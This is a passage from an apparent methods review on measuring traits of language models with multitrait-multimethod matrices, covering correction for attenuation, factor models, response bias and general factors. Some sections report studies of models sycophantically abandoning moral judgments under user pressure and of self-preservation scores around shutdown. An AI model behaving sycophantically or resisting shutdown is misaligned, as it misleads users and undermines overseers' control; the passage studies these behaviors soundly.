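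Li and Ni instead correct a correlation only if both reliabilities differ significantly from zero, and then divide by the upper limits of the reliabilities' confidence intervals to avoid overcorrecting. With 50 cases, the rule left the correlation uncorrected in 87% of simulations. With 500, it usually led to a correction and cut the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Studies that use whole models as cases rarely have close to 500, so when reliability is low, it is usually better to collect more scenarios or items.

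Correlated errors can also produce a correlation between unrelated scores, which correction then enlarges. Suppose a researcher takes the judge's grades and the probe readings from the same replies. If a model happens to write an unusually flattering set, both of its scores will be too high. When the true scores are uncorrelated, both reliabilities are 0.50, and the errors correlate at 0.30, the observed correlation will be 0.15, and correction will double it to 0.30. Saccenti and colleagues show that correlated errors can also reverse the sign of a correlation.

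When models are the cases, the researcher can avoid this by grading one set of replies and reading the probe on another. If the cases are conversations instead, an unusually flattering reply is part of what both measures should detect.

### Reporting raw and corrected values

Because of these problems, researchers should report the raw correlation, both reliabilities, how they estimated them, and the corrected correlation, with intervals for both correlations. They should correct every correlation in the matrix, because correcting only the same-trait correlations would make the traits look more distinct than they are.

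The interval for the corrected value has to include the uncertainty in the reliabilities. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives an approximate standard error for this:

√{ s²/(Rx·Ry) + ¼ · r²/(Rx·Ry) · [(sx/Rx)² + (sy/Ry)²] }

Here r is the observed correlation, s is its standard error, and sx and sy are the standard errors of the two reliabilities. The common Hunter–Schmidt interval uses only the first term and so treats the reliabilities as exact.

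In the first example, suppose both measures have ten items and the reliabilities come from the same 25 models. The corrected correlation is 0.60. Its Hunter–Schmidt interval runs from 0.02 to 1, which appears to rule out zero, but Moss's formula gives an interval from −0.04 to 1. Both intervals are rough with so few models, but the wider one includes zero, as does the raw interval of −0.04 to 0.66, so the two measures might be unrelated.

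## Separating trait from method with statistical models

Correcting for attenuation removes random error but not consistent method effects, such as the one that links the self-report questionnaires in the invented matrix. Statistical models try to estimate how much of each score comes from the trait and how much from the method. Most start from one equation:

score = a · trait + b · method + error

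The trait and the method are latent variables, or factors, which researchers infer from the correlations rather than observe directly. Their coefficients, a and b, are called loadings. If the score and both factors have a variance of 1 and the factors are uncorrelated, the trait accounts for a² of the score's variance, the method for b², and everything else for 1 − a² − b².

Suppose a second measure has loadings a′ and b′, the two traits correlate φ, and the two methods correlate ψ. The equation then implies these correlations between the measures:

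- Same trait, different methods: aa′ + bb′ψ
- Different traits, same method: aa′φ + bb′
- Different traits, different methods: aa′φ + bb′ψ

### A worked decomposition

If the methods are uncorrelated (ψ = 0), two measures of one trait correlate only because of that trait, and their correlation is the product of their trait loadings. In the invented matrix, self-reported sycophancy correlates 0.36 with sycophantic behavior and 0.32 with the sycophancy probe, and the last two correlate 0.45 with each other. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the loadings of behavior and the probe:

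a² for self-report = 0.36 × 0.32 / 0.45 ≈ 0.26

The trait therefore explains about 26% of the variance in self-reported sycophancy. To find the method's share, the researcher looks at the correlations within self-report. Self-reported sycophancy and caution correlate 0.62, partly because the traits themselves are related. Correlations across methods suggest that the two traits correlate about 0.60, which accounts for 0.15 of the 0.62. The method accounts for the other 0.47. The same calculation leaves 0.47 for sycophancy with risk-taking and 0.49 for caution with risk-taking, so

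b² for self-report = 0.47 × 0.47 / 0.49 ≈ 0.45

The reliabilities in the matrix show how much of the remainder is random error. What is left after that is specific to one measure, such as a quirk of the sycophancy items that the other questionnaires don't have. For the three sycophancy measures, the shares are as follows (rounded, so they may not add up to 100%):

| Sycophancy measure | Trait | Method | Specific to this measure | Random error |
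|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 51% | −2% | 31% | 20% |
| Self-report | 26% | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| Probe | 40% | 5% | 40% | 15% |

The −2% estimate is impossible because a variance can't be negative. The behavioral tests share almost no method variance, so small irregularities in the correlations are enough to push the estimate below zero. These impossible estimates are called Heywood cases, and they are a common problem with the models below.

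### Three latent-variable models

Confirmatory factor analysis estimates all the loadings and factor correlations together by finding the values that best reproduce the whole matrix. Its main versions for multitrait-multimethod data differ in how they treat method.

The *correlated traits, correlated methods* model gives every measure a trait factor and a method factor. Trait factors may correlate with each other, and so may method factors, but the model allows no correlation between the two kinds. Marsh and colleagues call it the conceptual "gold standard" because it treats traits and methods alike. They don't consider it the empirical gold standard, because it often fails even on data simulated to fit it.

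One reason is that several solutions can fit equally well. Suppose all nine measures have the same trait loading and the same method loading. These two solutions then imply exactly the same matrix:

| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from trait (a²) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Variance from method (b²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between traits (φ) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods (ψ) | 0 | 0.25 |

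In both solutions, measures correlate 0.40 if they share a trait, 0.40 if they share a method, and 0.10 if they share neither, so no amount of data could show which solution is right. Real loadings are never exactly equal, but Kenny (2012), in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, points out that they are often close enough to cause estimation problems. The software may then fail to converge or may return a negative variance.

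These failures are frequent. Brannick and Spector found estimation problems in 17 of 18 published matrices (*Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*). Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart simulated simpler studies with one trait and three methods (*Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, 2015). With 250 or 1,000 cases, the model with correlated methods failed to converge about 35% of the time.

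The *correlated uniquenesses* model drops the method factors. Each score is a trait part plus an error, and the errors of measures that share a method may correlate. Kenny cites a study in which this model gave usable solutions 98% of the time, while the first model gave improper ones 77% of the time. But this model cannot separate method variance from random error, and it assumes that different methods are uncorrelated. If solution 2 above were true, the model would attribute all of the 0.40 to the trait, which accounts for only 0.30.

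Experts disagree about how much it matters that the correlated uniqueness model assumes uncorrelated methods. Conway, Lievens and colleagues, in *Bias in the Correlated Uniqueness Model for MTMM Data*, note that earlier simulations found little bias in the trait estimates, but they expected substantial bias when methods are correlated and have strong effects. Lance, Noble and Scullen (2002), in *A critique of the correlated trait-correlated method and correlated uniqueness models*, generally prefer the correlated trait-correlated method model despite its convergence problems. For language models, the assumption of uncorrelated methods is hard to defend because questionnaires and behavioral tests both score text that the same model writes in reply to a prompt.

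Eid, in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, proposed choosing one method as a reference and giving only the other methods a method factor:

reference score = trait + error

other score = a · trait + b · method + error

This model defines the trait as the error-free score on the reference method. If behavior is the reference, the self-report factor captures consistent differences in self-reports that behavior does not predict. Geiser and colleagues recommend this model when the methods are structurally different, as questionnaires and probes are. It is less suitable for interchangeable methods, such as judges drawn at random from a large pool.

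The factors in Eid's model have a clear meaning, but any bias in the reference method becomes part of the trait. The choice of reference also affects the results. Eid tried each method in turn as the reference, using ratings of 80 managers by their supervisors, subordinates and themselves. Self-ratings gave the best fit, but a standard test did not reject any of the three versions. It did not reject the other two models on the same data either, although the first of these gave one measure a negative trait loading, which would mean that better managers got lower ratings on that measure.

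A good fit does not show that a model is correct. In simulations by Geiser and colleagues, incorrect models usually passed the common tests of fit. When they gave every method a factor even though the methods were structurally different, one method factor often collapsed, meaning that none of its loadings differed significantly from zero. The trait factor then takes on the meaning of the method that lost its factor. The data thus determine which method serves as the reference, and the result may not hold up in another sample.

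### How many cases these models need

Three traits and three methods give nine measures, with 9 variances and 36 covariances, or 45 observed values. The three models estimate the following parameters from them:

| | Correlated methods | Correlated uniquenesses | One reference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait loadings | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Method loadings | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Trait variances and covariances | 3 | 3 | 6 |
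| Method correlations | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Error variances | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Error covariances | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 30 | 28 |

The model has 45 values for estimating 33 parameters regardless of the number of cases, but with few cases each value is imprecise. With 60 language models, the correlation of 0.45 between sycophantic behavior and the probe has a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.63. The earlier formula gives a trait share for self-report of 52% at the lower limit and 18% at the upper limit, even if the other two correlations are exactly right.

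A common rule of thumb is five cases per parameter, or 165 cases for the first statistical model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used fewer cases than that model has parameters. According to *Small Samples, Big Insights*, samples below about 200 cases risk convergence failures and impossible estimates. Language models from the same family also provide less information than the same number of independent cases.

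Marsh and colleagues avoid method factors by estimating an error-free correlation between every pair of measures and applying the Campbell–Fiske criteria to those correlations. This also needs a large sample, because a model with three items for each of nine measures would have 90 parameters (27 loadings, 27 error variances and 36 correlations).

Persona prompts can supply enough cases. Serapio-García and colleagues had 1,250 combinations per language model, or 38 per parameter, but they used only 50 biographies, so the effective number may be closer to 1.5 per parameter. Even with a thousand distinct biographies, the factors would describe differences between personas rather than between language models.

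As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a latent-variable multitrait-multimethod model of a psychological trait fitted to data from language models. The existing matrices rely on correlations. The closest work is on language models as judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, models each judge's score as the quality of the answer plus an error common to all judges plus individual error. Six judges graded 499 math and science answers, but their scores failed a check of the model's assumption that quality affects every judge's score equally. A more flexible model that let the loadings differ was unstable and did not recover the biases Sunkavalli had added to a set of reference scores.

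### Alternatives for small samples

One option is to keep the factor model and add a prior, a statement of which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Suppose 25 language models give an estimated method loading of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.4. This is impossible, because the method would explain 121% of the variance. If earlier studies suggest a loading of about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, weighting both values by their precision gives

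(1.1/0.4² + 0.5/0.2²) / (1/0.4² + 1/0.2²) = 0.62

Lüdtke, Ulitzsch and Robitzsch (2021), in *A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, describe several Bayesian estimators that can stabilize factor models in this way. *Analyzing small data sets using Bayesian estimation* cites evidence that three cases per parameter can be enough for some models, which would still mean 99 cases here. In the example, the prior gets 80% of the weight, so the result mostly reflects the researcher's assumptions. Priors taken from studies of people may also be wrong for language models. Researchers should therefore report how the result changes under several reasonable priors.

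Another option is a mixed model with crossed effects, which splits the variance as generalizability theory does and estimates far fewer quantities:

score = mean + case + case × trait + case × method + remainder

The case term is a language model's general level across all nine measures. The next two terms show how far the model departs from that level on a particular trait or with a particular method. In *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, Huang and Jeon (2022) explain how to fit such models with standard software and warn that leaving out a crossed term can bias the other variance estimates.

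For standardized scores, this model needs only four variances, which can be estimated from the averages in the invented matrix. Correlations average 0.367 between measures that share a trait, 0.331 between those that share a method and 0.146 between those that share neither. The general level therefore accounts for about 0.15 of the variance, trait for 0.367 − 0.146, or about 0.22, and method for about 0.19, leaving a remainder of about 0.45. To keep to four variances, the model assumes that all three methods have the same method variance, whereas in the earlier decomposition nearly all the method variance was in self-report.

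Researchers already use crossed designs to study the scores that language models give to texts. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts on several constructs. Differences between texts explained only 34.4% of the variance in scores on average, and 13% for integrity. The remaining variance includes some models giving higher scores overall than others, which would not lower the correlation between models' scores.

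A partial Mantel test works directly on the correlation matrix. The researcher treats each of the 36 correlations as an observation and fits a regression:

correlation = β₀ + β₁ · same trait + β₂ · same method

"Same trait" is 1 if the two measures in a correlation share a trait and 0 if they don't, and "same method" is coded the same way for methods. In the invented matrix, β₁ is 0.22 and β₂ is 0.19, which match the trait and method variances in the crossed model. An ordinary significance test would be wrong because each measure appears in eight of the 36 correlations, so the correlations are not independent. Instead, the researcher shuffles the measures' labels many times and checks how often the shuffled labels give coefficients at least as large as the real ones.

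Shuffling labels does not account for having few language models or several from one family, so the researcher should also resample families. The result can also depend on what counts as the same method. Two behavioral tests might count as one method because both use free-text replies, or as two because different judges grade them.

Item response models use the answers to individual test items instead of total scores. In the simplest one, the probability that a language model gives the sycophantic answer to an item is

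P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ − b))]

where θ is the language model's level of sycophancy and b is how hard the item is to endorse. With θ = 1 and b = 0, the probability is 0.73. To compare two tests, the researcher fits one version with a single θ per language model for both tests and another with a separate θ for each test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, who also used the partial Mantel test, hid 20% of the answers and checked which version predicted them better.

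If giving each language model a separate θ for each test predicts its answers no better than a single θ, one dimension is enough to describe both tests. That dimension could still reflect a shared method rather than a trait. If a single θ works for the sycophancy and caution questionnaires but not for the sycophancy questionnaire and a behavioral test of sycophancy, method probably matters more than trait. Testing 50 language models on 200 items gives 10,000 answers, but only 50 cases for judging whether the traits correlate across models.

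### Flaws that several methods share

None of these techniques can separate a trait from an error that affects all its measures equally. If every sycophancy score contains the trait T and the same unrelated error D, the covariance between any two of them is

var(T) + var(D)

A covariance of 0.40 could come entirely from sycophancy, or half from sycophancy and half from a tendency to write warmly that every method scores as sycophancy. The data determine only the sum, so more cases would make the estimate of that sum more precise without separating its parts. Sunkavalli proves a version of this for judges, in which a bias that affects all judges and reference scores equally counts as quality.

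A flaw that only some methods share can make the unaffected method look worst. Suppose the sycophancy probe and the behavioral test depend on the same automated grader, whose mistakes account for 0.15 of the 0.45 correlation between them. With the full 0.45, the estimated trait shares are 51% for behavior, 40% for the probe and 26% for self-report. Removing the grader's contribution lowers the correlation to 0.30, and the shares become 34%, 27% and 38%. Self-report is the best of the three measures, but it appeared to be the worst because it did not share the grader's mistakes.

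Choosing a reference method does not help if the reference shares the judges' common error. Sunkavalli simulated two sets of reference scores for a panel of judges. The second set's errors correlated 0.50 with the judges' common error, and the method for estimating this correlation assumed that the first set was free of that error. The estimate was correct when the assumption held, but it fell to about zero when the first set's errors correlated 0.60 with the common error, so the biased second set appeared unbiased.

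A statistical model can sometimes detect a flaw that several measures share, if other measures don't have it and the researcher thinks to include a factor for it. In *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*, Schimmack reanalyzed data on the Implicit Association Test, a reaction-time task meant to measure hidden racial attitudes. A model without a method factor for this test and its variants fit acceptably and implied that 43% of the variance in scores was valid. Adding the factor improved the fit and lowered that estimate to 22%.

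If all the methods use similar language models, they may share the same errors, leaving no unaffected measure to reveal them. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, three language models rated 1,626 occupations on six types of vocational interest. Ratings of the same type by different models correlated 0.949 on average, while correlations between ratings of different types averaged close to zero. This multitrait-multimethod matrix looks almost ideal, but the models had the same prompt and some of the same training data. The paper therefore treats the result as evidence of agreement, not accuracy. Testing accuracy would require a measure from another source, such as ratings by people who work in those occupations.

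## Response bias in questionnaires and choice tasks

In the invented matrix, about 45% of the variance in the sycophancy questionnaire came from the method. In real questionnaires, one likely source of such variance is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labeled option whatever the item says. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with any statement. Researchers can detect response bias from the questionnaire alone if agreement indicates more of the trait on some items and less on others.

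Agreeing with a forward-keyed item for flattery, such as "I praise people more than their work deserves", indicates more flattery, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I tell people when their work is poor", indicates less. A model that flatters should agree with the first item and disagree with the second, but a model that tends to pick high numbers regardless of the item will agree with both.

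### Separating trait from bias

Let θ be a model's trait level on the answer scale, m the midpoint of the scale and b the model's bias. Leaving out random error, the average answers to forward items (F) and reverse items (R) are

F = θ + b

R = (2m − θ) + b

The reverse mean contains 2m − θ because a high trait level produces low answers to reverse items. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b, and adding them removes θ:

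θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reverse items of a five-point flattery scale, whose midpoint is 3. Its trait level is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is only 0.2 above the midpoint on flattery, and the other 0.8 of its forward score above the midpoint comes from a tendency to give high answers.

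The usual way to score a questionnaire is to flip the answers to reverse items, so that 3.6 becomes 2.4, and average everything. If p is the proportion of reverse items, the result is

score = θ + (1 − 2p)·b

The model in the example would score 4.0 with no reverse-keyed items, 3.6 if a quarter were reverse-keyed, and 3.2, which is its trait level, if half were.

An unbalanced questionnaire distorts the correlations in the matrix. Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) point out in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* that people's response styles can raise correlations between rating-scale questionnaires and lower their correlations with other kinds of measure. If all the method variance in the invented questionnaires is response bias, and the researcher removes it by balancing the items, the correlation between self-reported sycophancy and caution falls from 0.62 to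 about 0.28. The correlation between self-reported sycophancy and sycophantic behavior rises from 0.36 to about 0.49. Self-reported sycophancy then passes Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, which it failed before the items were balanced.

Choice tasks can also be keyed in both directions. If the risky gamble is option B in one problem and option A in another, a risk-seeking model will switch letters, while a model biased toward the letter B will choose B both times.

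### Bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff applied these formulas in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They used a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with nearly equal numbers of forward and reverse items for each trait. They gave it to 56 instruct models without personas, asking each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

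Differences in the trait (θ) move the forward and reverse means in opposite directions, while differences in bias (b) move them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between the means is var(b) − var(θ). The correlation between forward and reverse means ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across people, depending on the trait, and from +0.61 to +0.81 across models.

If random error is negligible, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance that trait and bias produce together. For neuroticism, r was +0.68 in models and −0.82 in people, so bias accounted for 84% of this variance between models and 9% between people. Across all five traits, this share was 81–90% between models and 9–16% between people.

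These percentages are ratios, so they could be high because models differ greatly in bias or because they hardly differ in the trait. Both were true here, with trait estimates clustered near the midpoint and bias estimates spread widely above and below zero. A general habit of agreeing can't explain the result, since some models leaned high and others low. Five models gave the same number for every item, but they can't explain it either, because the correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74 without them.

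Among the 46 open models (1 to 70 billion parameters), larger models were only slightly less biased. The correlations between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, and none was significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the typical person's on openness and extraversion.

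Meyer and colleagues then compared 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales, 21 self-report scales on risk and three tasks that involve choosing between gambles. For each instrument, they calculated the average correlation between items after flipping the scores on reverse items. In models, this average correlated −0.95 with the proportion of reverse items, compared with −0.41 in people. Instruments with few or no reverse items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 in models, which would normally be considered excellent reliability. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one choice task.

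Response bias can inflate alpha when all items are keyed in the same direction. Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in each item, bias for 40% and noise for 50%. Any two forward-keyed items then correlate 0.50, and ten of them have an alpha of 0.91. If five of the ten are reverse-keyed, a forward-keyed item and a reverse-scored item correlate 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30, and alpha drops to 0.37, although the models have not changed. A researcher who tried to improve a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire by dropping the items that fit worst would tend to drop the reverse-keyed ones, which are the only protection against bias.

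The evidence on choice tasks is more limited than that on questionnaires. It comes from only three tasks, and in one of them the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that takes risks to avoid losses but chooses the safe option for gains could therefore appear to favor one position.

### Leaning toward "no"

On yes/no questions, language models are often biased toward "no", the opposite of human acquiescence. Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. In English, replacing a choice between two named answers with a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%. When the question was "Do you disagree…?", so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five models still answered "no" more often, so their bias was toward the word rather than toward disagreement.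 Braun found no consistent pattern in German and Polish.

Newer models have the same problem. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the act in a story was wrong and, separately, whether it was right. In all 48 combinations of model and language, the answers leaned toward "no", by 0.11 on average. A model with that bias might judge an act wrong in 50% of its answers when the question is "Was it wrong?" and in 72% when the question is "Was it right?" (Both figures refer to the same judgment, so here half their sum gives the judgment and half their difference gives the bias.)

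A yes/no bias near zero can hide larger biases that offset each other. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured the bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores indicate a lean toward "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, of which −0.70 was tied to the word and −0.21 to its position in the list of options. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08, but when the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it favored whichever answer affirmed the question by 0.42. Because "yes" is always the affirming answer in a yes/no question, a lean away from the word can hide a lean toward affirming.

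This bias can also enter behavioral scores. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether models abandon a moral judgment when a user objects. Without an objection, the excess of "yes" or "no" answers was at most 6.6 percentage points in any model. When a user stated the opposite view with certainty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted 26.4 points toward "no". A test with only one phrasing of the question would overestimate or underestimate sycophancy by half of that shift, depending on the phrasing. If the self-report also used yes/no questions, the two methods could agree because the model favored the same word in both.

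### Real differences between models

None of this means that models are interchangeable. In the *Machine individuality* study of April 2026, Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open models rate words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting or how moral each word is. With five repeats, this produced 74.9 million ratings, which they split into parts:

rating = overall mean + word + model + word × model + noise

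The word term is the part of the ratings that the models share. The model term is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, which is treated as bias. The combined term is the part specific to one model's rating of one word. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with a gender. In data simulated without this effect, it stayed below 0.033%. A model's peculiarities on one quality were also easier to predict from its peculiarities on the other 13 than from other models' peculiarities.

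This is compatible with the finding that bias dominates questionnaire scores, because one study looks at differences on individual items and the other at differences in averages. Suppose a model rates "thunder" two points more exciting than other models do, and "casino" two points less. The model differs from the others on both words, but the differences cancel in a questionnaire score, which is an average across items. The 16.9% is therefore not evidence that models differ in broad traits such as sycophancy.

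The word study also separates bias from individuality differently. It had no reverse-keyed ratings, so a model that really did find everything more exciting would count as biased. Some of the 16.9% could also be a response style. If the other models rate two words 2 and 8 and one model rates them 1 and 9, its deviations average zero, so the analysis counts them as individual views, even though the model may only be using the ends of the scale more.

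Models also show individual patterns of moral judgment when both wordings are balanced. After Huang and colleagues removed what the models agreed on about each story, a model's choices between two written-out opinions most resembled its own choices in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. When the models answered in free sentences, the count was only 15.

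### Socially desirable answers

Reverse items do not detect socially desirable responding, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A model that describes itself too favorably agrees with "I am honest with people" and disagrees with "I mislead people", as an honest model would, so the half-difference includes the exaggeration in the trait score. This distorts correlations if some models exaggerate more than others.

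*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reported social desirability bias in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. According to *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, earlier work found that the bias appears when models infer that someone is evaluating them and was stronger in more recent models.

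One remedy is to make the model choose between similarly flattering statements. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models 50 invented personalities and had them fill in a Big Five questionnaire twice for each, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress moved all five traits in the desirable direction in every model, and all 45 shifts were significant. They then paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and asked which was more accurate and by how much. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts were still significant.

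Under honest instructions, the paired format generally recovered the assigned personalities less accurately than ratings did, although most correlations with the true profiles stayed at 0.50 or above. Some of the difference may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment also shows only how far scores can move when a prompt asks for a good impression, so it leaves open how far they move without such a prompt.

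Forced choice also needs special scoring. If a researcher awards points to the chosen statements, every point for one trait is a point lost for another, and all models end up with the same total. With three traits of equal variance, the scores must then correlate −0.50 on average regardless of the models' traits, and in a matrix this could be mistaken for discriminant validity. Okada and colleagues avoided the problem with an item response model that treats each answer as the difference between how well the two statements fit. They also randomized which statement appeared on the left. *GYROval* (2026) repeats a warning from survey research that forced choice can replace one response effect with another.

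### Checks before self-reports enter the matrix

Researchers should use equal numbers of forward and reverse items for every trait and report the correlation between forward and reverse means across their own cases. If this correlation is positive before the reverse items are flipped, response bias accounts for more of the variation between cases than the trait does. The multitrait-multimethod matrix should contain the trait estimates. Correlating the bias estimates with the behavioral scores is also useful, since a clear correlation would suggest that the two methods share a response format effect. Researchers should estimate reliability by comparing balanced sets of items.

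Models that give the same answer to every item need separate treatment, because the formula assigns a trait level of exactly 3 to a model that always answers 5. That score looks moderate but contains no information about the trait.

For choice tasks, the researcher should swap the labels and the order of the options independently, and compare the results with free-text answers. In Huang's study, stances that judges extracted from free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with stances from rating scales. The researcher should also avoid negative questions, such as "Wasn't it wrong?" In the replies that Huang and colleagues examined, the opening "yes" or "no", interpreted by a fixed rule, contradicted the rest of the sentence 31.3% of the time after negative questions, compared with 3.3% after plain questions.

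Researchers can check for socially desirable responding by repeating the questionnaire with an instruction to make a good impression. Traits whose scores change a lot are candidates for the paired format, particularly if the desirability of the answers might also affect other methods.

Missing answers can also bias comparisons between models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports no valid answer for 13.3% of items overall, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate also varied by trait, at about 25% for extraversion on one questionnaire and below 3.4% for dominance. Averaging the remaining answers would score models on different items, so a study should report these rates by model and trait and compare models on the items they all answered.

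If the trait estimates barely differ between cases after these checks, a low correlation with behavior is uninformative.

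## General factors that make different traits look alike

A general factor is a single dimension that raises or lowers scores on many supposedly different traits together. It can inflate correlations across methods as well as within them, whereas response bias mostly inflates correlations within one method. If a behavioral test of honesty and a caution questionnaire each load 0.7 on a general factor, they correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 even if they have nothing else in common.

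Suppose every measure in a matrix loads 0.7 on the general factor and 0.3 on its own trait. Measures of different traits then correlate 0.49, and two measures of the same trait correlate 0.49 + 0.3² = 0.58. Convergent validity looks strong, but the general factor accounts for 84% of that correlation. The gap of 0.09 technically satisfies Campbell and Fiske's second criterion, but a researcher would struggle to detect it with 60 models, because the 95% interval around 0.58 runs from 0.38 to 0.73.

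Unequal loadings on the general factor can make measures of different traits correlate more strongly than measures of the same trait. If the honesty test loads 0.8 on the general factor, the honesty questionnaire 0.5 and the caution questionnaire 0.9, the two honesty measures correlate 0.49, while the honesty test and the caution questionnaire correlate 0.72.

### Where a general factor could come from

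The oldest proposed general factor is evaluation, the tendency to see good qualities as going together, which psychologists call the halo effect. Psychologists still disagree about why people who describe themselves as agreeable also tend to describe themselves as conscientious, emotionally stable, outgoing and open. Some take this pattern as evidence for a general factor of personality, perhaps a kind of social effectiveness. Others attribute it mainly to flattering self-description, and point out that the correlations between traits shrink a lot when different people rate the different traits.

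Language models could learn from text which traits people associate with each other. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built a direction for each trait separately in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, and the overall arrangement of these directions matched the two main dimensions of human impressions, one social and one intellectual. Probes for different traits may thus overlap because people describe those traits together.

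Another possible general factor is how closely a model matches the assistant character that developers train. A third is capability, since a stronger model may do better on any test that requires understanding a complicated situation.

Questionnaires show signs of the first two. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires, on subjects from empathy to mindfulness. Models at one end of this component agreed more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable items. The paper suggests that developers may train models both to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human. But six rated properties of the items, including inner experience and social desirability, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. Response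 bias could account for some of the rest.

### One component behind 37 behaviors

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) looked for a general factor in behavior. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, privacy protection and power seeking. In one scenario, a user with depression wants to quit a stable job to become a day trader, against a therapist's advice, and begs the model for encouragement. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

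Petrova and Burden found that models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others. The correlations between behaviors averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The first component captured 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. They conclude that alignment behaves as one construct, much like the *g* factor in research on human intelligence, and suggest that training on one behavior may improve others.

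The first component is very unlikely to be a fluke. It accounted for 22.28 of the 37 units of variance, and in random data of the same size the largest component exceeded 5.34 only 5% of the time. But the study had fewer models than behaviors, so it had little chance of detecting smaller factors. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the structure may be unstable, but argue that several indicators agree, including a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. These indicators are not independent, since an average correlation of 0.54 across 37 behaviors already implies an alpha of about 0.98.

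Using one judge is another weakness. If Claude Opus 4.5 gives higher scores to a careful, measured style, models that write that way will gain on all 37 behaviors. Petrova and Burden found that the judge's scores correlated 0.84 with people's on 50 transcripts, and 0.77 and 0.72 with those of judges from OpenAI and Google on about 450. They also found almost no favoritism toward Claude models. But a judge that favors no developer can still base its scores on a general impression. People and the judge often disagreed about which specific failures had occurred, even when their overall scores were close, which is the pattern a halo effect would produce. A stronger test would correlate one judge's scores for one behavior with a different judge's scores for another.

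The third objection, which Petrova and Burden raise themselves, is that developers work on all these behaviors at once. A company that spends heavily on safety training will probably improve honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation together, even if each needs separate work. The factor would then reflect how much effort each developer makes, and training on honesty alone might leave privacy unchanged.

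Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, at −0.113. With 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the loading is too small to show a direction. Petrova and Burden interpret it as a sign that models with better general scores show less self-preservation. Their rubric seems to imply the opposite, because it gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch. If the analysis used those scores unchanged, the negative loading would mean that models with better general scores handled shutdown slightly worse.

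In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor fit badly and explained 47% of the variance. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

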